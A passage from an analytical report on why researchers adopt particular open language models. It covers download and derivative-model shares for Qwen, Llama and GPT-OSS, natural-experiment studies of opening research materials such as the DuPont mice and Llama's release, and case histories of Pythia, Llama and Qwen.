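The trend is less encouraging for fully open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Its figures come from internal Hugging Face records, which are more precise than the public ones because they exclude duplicate downloads. Fully open models may still have gained users, since total downloads grew so much. But most people who download models evidently do not insist on seeing the training data.

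Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are a fair guide despite their flaws, because other measures of use show the same trends. The measures agree better on countries than on model families. Their other main source is OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to many models. Chinese models lead there as well. But Llama fell from 37.4% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2025 to zero by August, while it remained second in total downloads. The zero is partly an artefact, since the data cover only each month's ten most-used open models, but customers clearly shifted away from Llama faster than researchers did. In January 2026 the leaders on OpenRouter were DeepSeek and Xiaomi, not Qwen.

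### Derivatives

A derivative takes more effort than a download, because someone has to adapt the model, upload the result and add a tag naming the base model. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads, and they exclude copies that were only converted to run on a personal computer.

Mistral was the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Llama was the base for 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then, Llama's had fallen to 11%. Because these are shares of each month's new uploads, they show a change in the default base model much sooner than cumulative downloads do. For example, Llama's lead in derivatives peaked a year before Qwen overtook it in total downloads.

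The change is hard to date precisely, but the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, which Lambert and Brand call pivotal, is a safer starting point for Qwen's rise than June 2024. They write that Qwen became the main choice of base as early as June, but they also explain that spam caused most of that month's jump.

Of these measures, counts of derivative models best show what people build on, because each derivative keeps its base model's architecture. They are less good at showing what researchers build on, because a derivative can be from a published experiment, a company's customer-service model or a hobbyist's weekend project, and researchers often fine-tune a model without uploading it. The counts also depend on uploaders filling in the base-model tag.

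The choice of which models to track also limits these counts. Lambert and Brand count derivatives only if the base model is on their list, which grew from 1,152 models in the earlier Interconnects article to about 1,500. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a newer collection of 792 models that the staff selected by hand. Such lists suit a study of the market leaders, but they could easily omit an experimental model from a small safety group, and the shares would then exclude its derivatives.

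### Why GPT-OSS does well on one measure and badly on another

Since small models dominate raw downloads, Lambert and Brand devised a measure that compares each model only with others of similar size and at the same age. They call it the Relative Adoption Metric:

score = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score of 1 means that a model is keeping pace with the tenth most downloaded model in its class. Using the tenth model instead of the average keeps one very popular model from distorting the comparison. Size means total parameters, even for models that use only some of them on each token, so DeepSeek-R1 counts as a 671-billion-parameter model although it uses 37 billion per token.

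OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days, making it one of the most successful releases by this measure. Yet GPT-OSS appears in only 0.7% of Dunivin's single-family papers and 6.4% of the multi-family ones.

Much of the conflict arises because the scores and Dunivin's percentages compare GPT-OSS with different groups of models. After 180 days, the GPT-OSS model had 21.5 million downloads. DeepSeek OCR, a model with 3 billion parameters, had 21.4 million at the same age but scored only 2.30. Dividing downloads by scores gives about 1.1 million downloads for the tenth-ranked model in the larger size class and about 9.3 million for the one in the smaller class. GPT-OSS scored higher because its size class had few popular models. Dunivin's percentages compare GPT-OSS with every family of every size, including closed ones.

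Size adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS also has high raw downloads. By May 2026 the 120-billion-parameter model had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its class, and the 20-billion version had 68.3 million. OpenAI's monthly downloads had already passed those of all Mistral's releases combined, yet Mistral appears in almost twice as many multi-family papers.

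Timing probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, and Dunivin's latest figures cover papers from January to June 2026. Many of the researchers would have chosen their models before GPT-OSS existed, so Dunivin expects GPT-OSS's share to rise. Qwen also started slowly, with only 1% of new derivatives a few months after its first release.

The number of models in a family also affects its count. Dunivin counts a paper once for each family, whichever versions it used, so a family with many sizes and specialised versions has more chances to be counted. For 2026, Dunivin found 1,973 papers that used GPT-OSS, or nearly 1,000 for each of OpenAI's two models. Dunivin found 21,555 that used Qwen, or at most about 330 for each model, since the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models. These averages are rough because one paper can use several versions and most researchers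 concentrate on a few. Still, they suggest that the GPT-OSS models are more popular with researchers than the family's small share implies.

Some of the difference must also come from who downloads the models, since businesses can adopt a model without writing a paper about it. Academic hardware is a less convincing explanation. The larger model would be hard to fine-tune on the four GPUs that Khandelwal and colleagues found typical, but the smaller one is well within the size range researchers commonly use.

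GPT-OSS is very popular for its size and age, but it has not become a research default. Counting each model's papers by months since release would show whether it is becoming one. Adjusted downloads are particularly risky for a safety group to rely on, since it could choose a size class with few models, score well on that measure and still have almost no researchers using its model.

### Why these counts cannot show that a release caused the research

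If a doctoral student fine-tunes Qwen in 2026 to test a new training method, her paper adds one to Qwen's total. She would probably have tested the same method on Llama if Alibaba had never released Qwen, so the release changed which model she used but not her research question.

Counts of papers, downloads or derivative models measure what people did with a release, but not what they would have done without it. The student would have done almost the same work, but someone whose study needs Pythia's checkpoints might not have been able to do the project at all.

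Use of a model can also rise for other reasons. Interconnects says Chinese open models have been adopted mainly because they are the most capable ones available. If that is right, Qwen's success is better evidence of demand for capable models than of what releasing weights can do for a weaker design. Existing interest in a subject can also increase use. When many researchers already want to study reasoning, more of them will use models that reason, and developers will have more incentive to release such models.

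Shares also don't show whether the total has changed. Qwen's 69% of new derivatives could be work that would otherwise have used Llama, or work that nobody would otherwise have done. Llama's share of papers is falling, but the number of papers that use it could still be growing.

The work of Miller and colleagues comes closest to showing that open releases cause changes in what researchers study. Nobody can compress a model or continue its pretraining without its weights, so the papers that did either depended on released weights. This supports a claim about open releases as a whole, but only weakly supports one about any single release, because a researcher who wanted to compress a model in 2024 had several open models to choose from.

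Llama's share of derivatives peaked the month after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Qwen's began its long climb after Qwen 2.5 that September. Changes so soon after a release are also good evidence that releases affect which model people build on. They don't show how much research the releases added. Estimating that would require finding comparable material that stayed closed over the same period and measuring how much work on it grew anyway.

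## Natural experiments: what happens when a research material is opened

Economists have made this comparison for laboratory mice and other biological materials, and one has attempted it for Llama. They relied on natural experiments, in which an outside event opens one material to researchers but leaves access to a similar one unchanged.

### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If a company opens model A to researchers while access to model B stays the same, the estimated effect on publication is the change in the number of papers on A minus the change in the number on B.

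| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (opened) | 10 papers | 18 papers | +80% |
| Model B (same access as before) | 20 papers | 24 papers | +20% |

Papers on B rose by 20% even though B was not opened, so the field was growing anyway. At that rate, papers on A would have risen to 12. They rose to 18, so the estimated effect of opening A is 6 extra papers, or 50%.

The estimate is right only if A would otherwise have grown at the same rate as B. Economists usually check whether the two grew at similar rates beforehand, but this can't rule out that the company opened A because it expected interest to surge. The method also overstates the effect if opening A draws researchers away from B, because each one who switches adds to A's count and subtracts from B's without changing the total amount of research.

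### The DuPont mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for engineering mice. The Onco technique inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox switches off a gene only in chosen tissues. A third technique, Knock-out, deletes a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on it but never enforced the patent against other researchers.

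DuPont enforced its patents. Its licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited how they could share mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any product that came from the work. Very few universities signed. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an end to most of these restrictions, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Academics could use the mice under a short standard licence, with no royalties and no claims on later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeder of research mice, would supply them.

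*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used these agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new mouse publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper. The study tracked citations to 2,171 such papers from 1987–1998. The agreements opened 130 of the mice (28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco), and the other 2,041 (1,895 Knock-out mice and 146 with natural mutations) served as the comparison group. The estimates control for each paper's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. They measure each agreement's effect starting two years later, to give new work time to be published.

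The 2009 draft gives these effects on the yearly counts for an opened mouse:

| What Murray and colleagues counted | Effect of opening the mouse |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| Senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior authors who had | +13% (could be chance) |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to it | −7.5% (could be chance) |
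| Journals new to research on that mouse | +38% |
| Journals that had already published on it | +20% |

The increase in citations was 22% over the first three years and 43% after that, so it was more than a brief rush to try something new.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) published the final version under the same title. In the abstract, they repeat that openness brought in new researchers and more varied research, and add that it did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The abstract no longer mentions a rise in total follow-on research, which is a reason to put less weight on the 30% increase than on the findings about who used the mice and for what.

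*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) charts how research topics changed for mice first described in 1992–94. Research on a given mouse normally adds fewer new keywords each year, as scientists use up the obvious questions. This decline continued for Knock-out mice, but new keywords became more common for Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements. The likely reason is that before the agreements, a laboratory with a licence could continue its existing work, but an outsider would not pay a high price to try a speculative idea.

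### Access and permission

The two agreements changed different things. The Jackson Laboratory's director had announced in 1992 that it would supply Onco mice without a licence, so scientists could get them if they were willing to risk a lawsuit. The 1999 Onco agreement mainly removed the legal risk. No public supplier offered Cre-lox mice before 1998, so the Cre-lox agreement gave many laboratories access for the first time.

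Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. Citations to Cre-lox mice more than doubled in journals of basic research and did not change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no clear change in basic ones. The Cre-lox result depends on only 28 mice, but the pattern makes sense, because physical access matters most to someone starting an exploratory project, while someone who hopes to sell the result cares most about legal permission.

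Meta released the first Llama under a non-commercial licence and Llama 2 under one that allowed commercial use. If models resemble mice in this respect, the first release should have done more for basic research and the change of licence more for applied work, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Added research or moved research

The mouse results are credible partly because scientists could not predict when DuPont would agree or on what terms, even though they had lobbied for years. Before the agreements, citations to the DuPont mice also followed much the same course as citations to Knock-out mice, although there were so few DuPont mice that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

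It is harder to rule out that scientists switched from the comparison mice to the opened ones. In an average year, the 130 opened mice received about 1,700 citations in total and the comparison mice about 41,000. A 30% rise for the opened mice is therefore 400 or 500 citations a year. If all of these came from scientists who would otherwise have used a comparison mouse, the comparison group would have lost only about 1% of its citations, a drop that would be hard to detect. The agreements made the opened mice more popular, but the extra work could be research that would have happened anyway on other mice.

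The results on variety have a similar limit. Murray and colleagues counted a keyword as new for a mouse if no earlier paper citing that mouse had it, even if hundreds of papers on other mice did. Someone who moved an established line of diabetes research from a Knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox one would add new keywords for the Cre-lox mouse without widening the range of topics in biology as a whole. They also counted each keyword only once a year for each mouse, so they would have missed any increase in how often papers used familiar keywords.

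### Public collections

A biologist who has published work on a new material can keep it in the laboratory or deposit it in a biological resource centre. According to MIT News, these centres are government-funded collections that serve as "living libraries" for life scientists. Simply comparing deposited materials with undeposited ones would exaggerate the centres' effect, because scientists are more likely to deposit materials they expect others to want.

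Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying materials that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to how promising they were, often long after the original paper was published. If a laboratory closed and its whole collection moved, for example, the good and bad materials would move together. Furman and Stern could then compare citations to the same paper before and after the deposit, using difference-in-differences to account for how citations would have changed anyway.

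Furman and Stern found that the deposited materials were already more influential before they were deposited, and that depositing them increased citations further. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the effect grew with time and depended on the economic and institutional conditions at the time of deposit.

These materials already existed, and other scientists had read about them. The change was that an institution now checked and distributed them. For models, the closest equivalent is moving weights from a research group's own website to a maintained public one, with documentation and a guarantee that everyone gets the same files. Stern told MIT News that distributing materials this way lowers the cost of the next round of research and makes its results more precise.

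Developers also choose which models to release, so comparing released and unreleased models would have the same problem as simply comparing deposited and undeposited materials.

### Llama and activity on GitHub

Habibi used difference-in-differences to study Meta's release of the first Llama model on 24 February 2023. He counted people's weekly contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because papers appear too slowly for a study of one event in such a fast-moving field. These contributions are mostly changes to code, but also include activities such as reviewing other people's changes.

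The affected group was about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models. Habibi left out Meta employees. He compared the group with about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the Go programming language and the Godot game engine. He avoided using other AI researchers for comparison because Llama might have affected them too.

He measured each person's activity relative to their own average before the release. The language-model researchers contributed less in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, and he left that week out of the estimates. Their activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off.

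| Estimate | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weekly estimate | +120% | +135% | +89% |
| Allowing the groups to have different trends | +134% | +145% | +113% |
| Comparison group weighted to match earlier trends | +111% | +125% | +77% |
| Daily estimate, ending the day before GPT-4's release | +34% | +31% | +40% |

The difference between academia and industry could easily be chance. Only about 1,600 of the researchers listed an industry employer, and the plausible range around the main estimate for them runs from 10% to 167%. The order is reversed in the daily figures. A separate count of changes to public code shows a clear increase only for academics. Company researchers may have done more work in private, and the licence also kept them from using Llama in products.

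The percentages make the increase look larger than it was. Going from one contribution every two weeks to two a week counts as a 300% increase, while going from 40 a week to 44 counts as 10%, although the second person added more. Habibi chose this measure so that the most active users would not dominate the average, but it gives a lot of weight to people who had done almost nothing before.

He also estimated the effect on the raw counts as a rise of 0.78 contributions per person per week. Another estimate from the raw counts is 1.133, which is probably a ratio and would then mean a rise of 13%. That would match the 0.78 if these researchers averaged about six contributions a week. Total activity therefore probably rose by much less than the main estimate seems to imply.

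### What else could have caused the rise

ChatGPT had appeared less than three months before Llama, and work on language models was already growing quickly. Habibi's affected group was becoming more active relative to the comparison group even before Llama's release. Adjusting for this trend hardly changes his estimates, but the adjustment assumes that the growth would have continued in a straight line. The game-engine programmers in the comparison group are also a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done that spring without Llama.

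Because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Habibi made a separate daily estimate that stops the day before. He also left out the first week after Llama's release, so this estimate uses only 11 days of activity. On 1 March OpenAI had begun selling programmers cheap access to the model behind ChatGPT, and his test cannot separate its effect from Llama's. The weekly estimates run well into May, so they also include the release of Pythia in April.

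Habibi also checked the deadlines of four major conferences. Only NeurIPS had one in the weeks after the release, on 17 May. Activity was just as high the following week, so a rush to meet the deadline doesn't explain the result.

The way he chose the affected group is a bigger concern. His list of papers runs to January 2024, so it includes people who took up language models in spring 2023 and published later that year. They would have become more active after February even if Llama had made no difference. He could address this by keeping only people who had published on language models before the release, then separating those who later used Llama from those who used only closed models. As he acknowledges, he had no direct data on who used Llama.

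He presents the result as evidence that an open release can stimulate research and does not claim to have measured the exact effect. That seems fair, although the evidence is weaker than in the mouse study. One advantage of his approach is that it follows people instead of materials. A researcher who only replaced GPT-J with Llama would not become more active overall, so a real increase would mean that the release had added work. It would not show that extra work on language models is good for safety, since that work may also speed up AI progress in general.

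### Whether openness widens or narrows research

Opening the mice brought in new people and new topics. People usually worry that a popular model will narrow research by drawing everyone to the same object. Both effects can occur together, because researchers can ask a wider range of questions while studying fewer things.

The same release can appear to widen research when measured by topics and narrow it when measured by models. For example, a field might publish 100 papers a year on ten models, all about the same four topics. After a major release, it might publish 150 papers a year on 12 topics, with 120 of them using the new model.

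Biology seems to have gone through something similar with mice. In the 1920s, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little campaigned to make mouse genetics central to cancer research. According to the magazine Cabinet, only 20% of the articles in the *Journal of Cancer Research* in 1925 were about mice, and just one used inbred mice or Little's genetic methods. By the time of the DuPont dispute, biologists relied heavily on this one animal and used it to study many other diseases as well as cancer. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Little, since mice also have practical advantages.

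The effect of a release probably depends on what else is available. Before the agreements, a biologist had a reason to choose a Knock-out mouse even when a Cre-lox mouse suited the question better. The agreements made more than 200 other mice available on similar terms, which should have spread research over more types of mouse. Meta's release instead gave one model an advantage over other models, so it should have concentrated research on that model, at least until other developers released comparable ones.

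One way to measure concentration is the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of each option's squared share)

Four options with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one option has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective number is only 1.9. Dunivin's counts of papers that used a single model family give an effective number of about 1.5 families in 2023 and between 3.5 and 4 in the first half of 2026. Research on language models has therefore become less concentrated while open models have spread. The counts can't show that the releases caused this, but they give little support to the idea that open models have narrowed the choice of families.

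The effective number of architectures has stayed close to 1 throughout, because nearly all of these families are transformers. Open releases have had almost no architectural variety to reduce, and they have not added much.

There is less evidence on whether open release widens the range of questions researchers study. Miller and colleagues found additional kinds of work among researchers with access to weights, which suggests that this access widens research. But nobody has yet tracked whether the topics studied with a particular model become more varied after its release, as Murray and colleagues did for mice.

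### Testing whether a release can change the architecture

None of these studies shows that a release moved researchers from one architecture to another. Llama is a transformer, like the open models people had used before it. The Cre-lox mice are a closer parallel, because scientists who adopted them took up a different technique. But Murray and colleagues followed mice rather than individual scientists, so their results don't show how many of the new users had previously worked with Knock-out mice.

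A group with a favoured design could test this by giving some laboratories early access:

1. Before the release, list the laboratories that have recently published research on the internals of transformers.
2. Choose half of them at random, and give those laboratories the weights, checkpoints and working analysis tools a year before everyone else.
3. Record every new project in both halves and the architecture it uses, including projects on transformers.
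4. After the general release, check whether the laboratories with early access choose the design again for their next project.

Making the list beforehand avoids the problem with Habibi's affected group, and choosing at random removes the need to assume that two different groups would have followed the same trend. If the early group starts more projects on the new design, recording transformer projects as well would show whether the release moved research or added to it. Fewer transformer projects would mean that laboratories had switched, while an unchanged number would mean that they had added work.

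The test would need many laboratories. Suppose 6% of laboratories with early access start a project on the design, compared with 2% of those without it, which use existing versions. With 400 laboratories in each group, that is 24 against 8, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 200 tries. With 100 in each group, it would be 6 against 2, which could easily be due to chance.

Giving half the laboratories early access to a design would probably understate the effect of a full release. In Arthur's account of increasing returns, a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so the restriction would hold back some of its growth. The restriction would also work against a group that wants its design to spread, and one laboratory could spoil the experiment by sharing the weights.

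A cheaper study could compare how often researchers use an architecture before and after popular analysis software begins to support it, with architectures still waiting for support as the comparison group. But programmers usually add support first for architectures that people already want. The study would need cases where the timing had some other cause, such as a volunteer's availability, just as Furman and Stern needed deposits unrelated to the quality of the material.

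## Case histories: Pythia, Llama and the change to Qwen

Nobody has yet run a randomised test of this kind on a language model, so the best evidence on why researchers adopt a particular model comes from the histories of the ones they adopted. Pythia, Llama and Qwen each became a default model for different researchers. Pythia's makers released it partly because they thought that releasing models would help AI safety, a reason that Meta and Alibaba did not stress.

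### EleutherAI's case for release

According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Outsiders repeatedly raised safety concerns about the plan, and EleutherAI responded in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

EleutherAI's main argument was that some safety research needs a large model and access to its internals. It thought the first AI system powerful enough to transform society might be a scaled-up transformer, with no new scientific idea behind it. If so, researchers could begin safety research on transformers that were still fairly harmless. EleutherAI was confident that models the size of GPT-3 were not a threat to the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. But if it had a model with a quadrillion parameters,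 thousands of times as many as GPT-3, it would keep it private, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

EleutherAI also thought that secrecy would achieve little. In its view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model with a simple method. EleutherAI expected a small number of very dangerous people and organisations to cause nearly all the harm, and doubted that anyone could keep the technology from them. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said the group's biggest influence would be to give academics access to models that industry labs would otherwise keep to themselves.

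Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) made the same case in *GPT-NeoX-20B* when they released a model with 20 billion parameters. They accepted that the release might speed up AI progress in general but judged that the benefits were greater, without trying to estimate either effect. As evidence, they cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models, all made possible by earlier releases. These works give some support to the claim that releases help researchers study risks, but they don't show how much of the work people would have done on other models.

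EleutherAI expected dangerous systems to be transformers, so it wanted more people to study transformers and kept its models close to the usual architecture. It only had to supply something that researchers already wanted and could not get, whereas a group releasing a design it favours also has to change what researchers want.

### What Pythia added to the weights

GPT-NeoX-20B came with checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps, but in only one size. Researchers who wanted to compare sizes could use the smaller GPT-Neo models, but EleutherAI had trained those on slightly different data, in different orders, with checkpoints at inconsistent intervals. If a large model behaved differently from a small one, the cause might be any of these differences, rather than size.

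Pythia removed most of the differences between models other than size. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of English text, and then the same eight on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model read the same text in the same order, about 2 million tokens at a time, for a total of 300 billion. The team also released a tool that reconstructs exactly what the models read at any step. They put consistency ahead of performance, using the same arrangement of attention and processing layers at every size even though they expected it to hurt the small models. To their surprise, Pythia still did about as well as Meta's OPT models of equal size.

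The Pythia researchers used these records to test whether a passage's position in the training data affects whether a model memorises it. By a common definition, a model has memorised a passage if, given the first 32 tokens, it reproduces the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly through the training run, although several of the researchers had expected more from late in the run, when a model has less time left to absorb text into general knowledge. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising private text by placing it early or late. With only the final weights, the researchers could have found that a model had memorised a passage, but not when the passage appeared in training.

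Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, then used the suite to predict which passages a large model would memorise from smaller or shorter training runs. Researchers are still working on this question with the same models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, asked why models memorise some passages that occur five times or fewer in the training data, while others seem to need many repetitions. For each model they followed 32 memorised passages of each kind, plus 64 that the model had not memorised, through the checkpoints. At each checkpoint they calculated two things:

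- how one training step on the passage would change the weights, and how far that change would improve the model's prediction of the passage
- whether a training step on other text would help that prediction or undo it

Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequently repeated passages, so the model needed further training on them. For the rare passages, training on other text mostly changed the weights in unrelated directions, and the model retained them. Eichin and colleagues could also remove memorised passages from the finished model by altering a small set of weights they had identified early in training.

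Eichin and colleagues' conclusion that much memorisation happens very early is less secure. By step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, the model already predicted the rare memorised passages better than the comparison passages. But if a passage occurs five times at random points during training, the chance that it has appeared by then is under 4%. Most of the early gap probably exists because the memorised passages are easier to predict. Someone could check this by using Pythia's record of the training order to find when each passage first appeared. Eichin and colleagues simulated the model's encounters with the passages instead of looking for the real ones.

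Eichin and colleagues also needed the running averages that training software uses to determine how far each weight moves at every step. EleutherAI did not include these in Pythia's public checkpoints, so the researchers had to omit one average and estimate the other from samples of the data.

### Watching an ability form

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the checkpoints to find out when models acquire simple abilities and which parts of the models are responsible. One of the four tasks was to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Ann threw the ball to" with the name that appears only once.

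They looked for the model's circuit for each task, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do it. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the model on the sentence above, but replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from a second sentence, in which Tom threw the ball and the model would normally answer "Ann". If the model still answered "Tom", the circuit was producing the answer. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated the search across the checkpoints of the models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

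Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which can specialise. In most of the models, heads that continue a repeated pattern appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, at about the time the models learned the name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the task about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

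Later in training, some heads stopped doing their original job and others took over, but the overall method stayed the same. A list of the particular heads in a finished model's circuit may therefore soon be out of date if the developer continues training, while a description of the method is more likely to last. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, so it is unclear whether the same holds for harder tasks.

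### Pythia's age and its successors

Researchers who choose Pythia tend to give practical reasons, and none of the three uses described here depends on it being a good model by current standards. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) cites its consistent architecture and frequent checkpoints. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used it because both the training text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are public, which made it possible to count how often each token appeared in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the neurons that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects. By one measure, the number of important neurons in the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 555 at an early checkpoint to 31 at the end of training.

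Pythia's age limits what researchers can study with it. EleutherAI finished the Pile, its training data, at the end of 2020, so the models contain nothing about later events, and nearly all the text is in English. The models were not trained for chat or reasoning. Those with fewer than a billion parameters did badly even at simple addition, so there is little point in looking in them for a circuit that does arithmetic.

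Users have also found gaps and faults in the checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) points out that there are none between steps 256 and 512, or between 512 and 1,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a defect in a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model. Because the models are widely used, a newcomer can learn about such problems from other people's papers.

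The Allen Institute for AI has released its fully open OLMo models since 2024. They are trained on far more text than Pythia, about 3 trillion tokens for one early version. Olmo 3 also includes a reasoning model whose entire training is publicly documented. This makes it suitable, unlike Pythia, for reinforcement learning experiments whose results can be undermined by undisclosed training data.

OLMo has not simply replaced Pythia, partly because of when its checkpoints begin. Tigges and colleagues left it out because some were missing at the time. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters:

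| Model | Text read before the first public checkpoint after training starts | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 0.07% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | 0.4% |

If the name-copying heads formed in OLMoE after as many tokens as in Pythia, they would already be present at OLMoE's first public checkpoint. Pythia is therefore still a good choice for studying the first stages of learning, while OLMo is better for studying reasoning or longer training.

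By 2026 several other model families were fully open, including LLM360's K2, the Swiss Apertus and AMD's Instella-MoE. OLMo is probably the best known, but it has a tiny fraction of Qwen's downloads and is not a general default. It may appeal most to people who need to know exactly what a model was trained on. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. This advice would favour OLMo and Pythia over more capable models with undisclosed training data.

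### How Llama became a template

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and offered the weights, for non-commercial use only, to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the weights online where anyone could download them. Habibi's estimate of how much Llama increased work on GitHub therefore probably includes the effect of the leak as well as the official release. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed most commercial use, although the largest companies still needed Meta's permission.

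Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a public letter in July 2024, when the company released Llama 3.1. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology. He also hoped that outside developers would improve the tools around Llama, which Meta could then use. His reasoning is close to the calculation in Habibi's economic model.

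Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* attributes Llama's early popularity among researchers to the four sizes of its first version, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, which fitted on certain popular GPUs. Other developers adopted similar sizes. Lambert and Brand found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters account for a third of all the downloads they track, and they treat this range as a separate class because Llama, Mistral and Qwen all have popular models in it.

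Llama's architecture spread too. Meta had combined three parts that others had already published: rotary position embeddings, which let attention take account of how far apart two tokens are; RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers passing through the model within a stable range; and SwiGLU, a variant of the small network that processes each position. Mistral's and Alibaba's first models used the same combination.

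A shortage of computing power is one reason developers copy earlier models. A team that can do only one large training run takes a risk with every part that nobody has tried at that size. Black and colleagues did not have enough computing power to test different training settings for GPT-NeoX-20B, so they calculated theirs from the published settings for GPT-3. They took the architecture almost unchanged from GPT-J, including the rotary embeddings, which Pythia also uses.

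Another reason to copy Llama was the software written for it. Soon after the first release, programmers wrote llama.cpp, which runs Llama on ordinary computers, and other tools followed. A new model with the same architecture could work in this software after small changes. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a newcomer that copied Llama started with a high fit.

Each of the three parts may simply be a good choice, so their spread is weak evidence of lock-in. They were easy to adopt and did not harm performance. Among the favoured designs, filtered training data could perhaps spread in the same way, but weight-sparse models would lose too much capability for a developer to adopt them.

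### Why researchers moved to Qwen

People have offered at least five explanations for Qwen's rise: its range of sizes, its licences, its quality, its frequent new versions and the growth of Chinese research. Looking at when each factor appeared, and comparing Qwen with a few other model families, helps to tell these explanations apart.

Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from the number of models in the family. In May 2026, four of the ten most downloaded models with fewer than a billion parameters were Qwen models, with 186 million downloads between them, and none were Llama models. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the two families compete most directly, Llama 3.1 was still first in Lambert and Brand's figures, with 152 million downloads against 134 million for the leading Qwen model. But a wide range of sizes was not enough on its own. Llama 2, with four models, had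 about six times as many downloads as Qwen 1.5, which had eight.

Interconnects says Llama succeeded despite a restrictive licence, while Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's popularity partly to its "permissive license". Lambert contributed to both accounts. Both descriptions can be right, because Llama 3's terms were generous compared with the first Llama's but strict compared with ordinary open-source licences. Llama led for two years even though some users needed a lawyer to interpret its terms, so Qwen's simpler terms may have helped it, particularly with companies, but can't have been decisive.

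Interconnects ranks quality first among the reasons for the change to Qwen, and describes licences, sizes and documentation as secondary. However, the usual evidence for quality doesn't quite fit the dates. Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Qwen's share of new derivatives had already begun to climb in September, and the model that took the lead in December was DeepSeek V3 rather than a Qwen model.

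Quality explains more of the change to Qwen if the comparison is limited to models small enough for researchers to train. DeepSeek's large models account for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters, but few academics could fine-tune one. Qwen's small models were unusually good at mathematics, programming and science, which made them the natural choice for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, one of the busiest areas of research in 2025.

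Qwen's new versions probably did more to keep its users than to attract them. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and then did little with the family. Meta's inactivity after Llama 4 cannot have started the change to Qwen, because Qwen already had at least 40% of new derivatives by May 2025, only a month after Llama 4 came out. Regular releases do not guarantee growth either, since Google and Mistral also kept releasing open models and neither gained much ground on Qwen.

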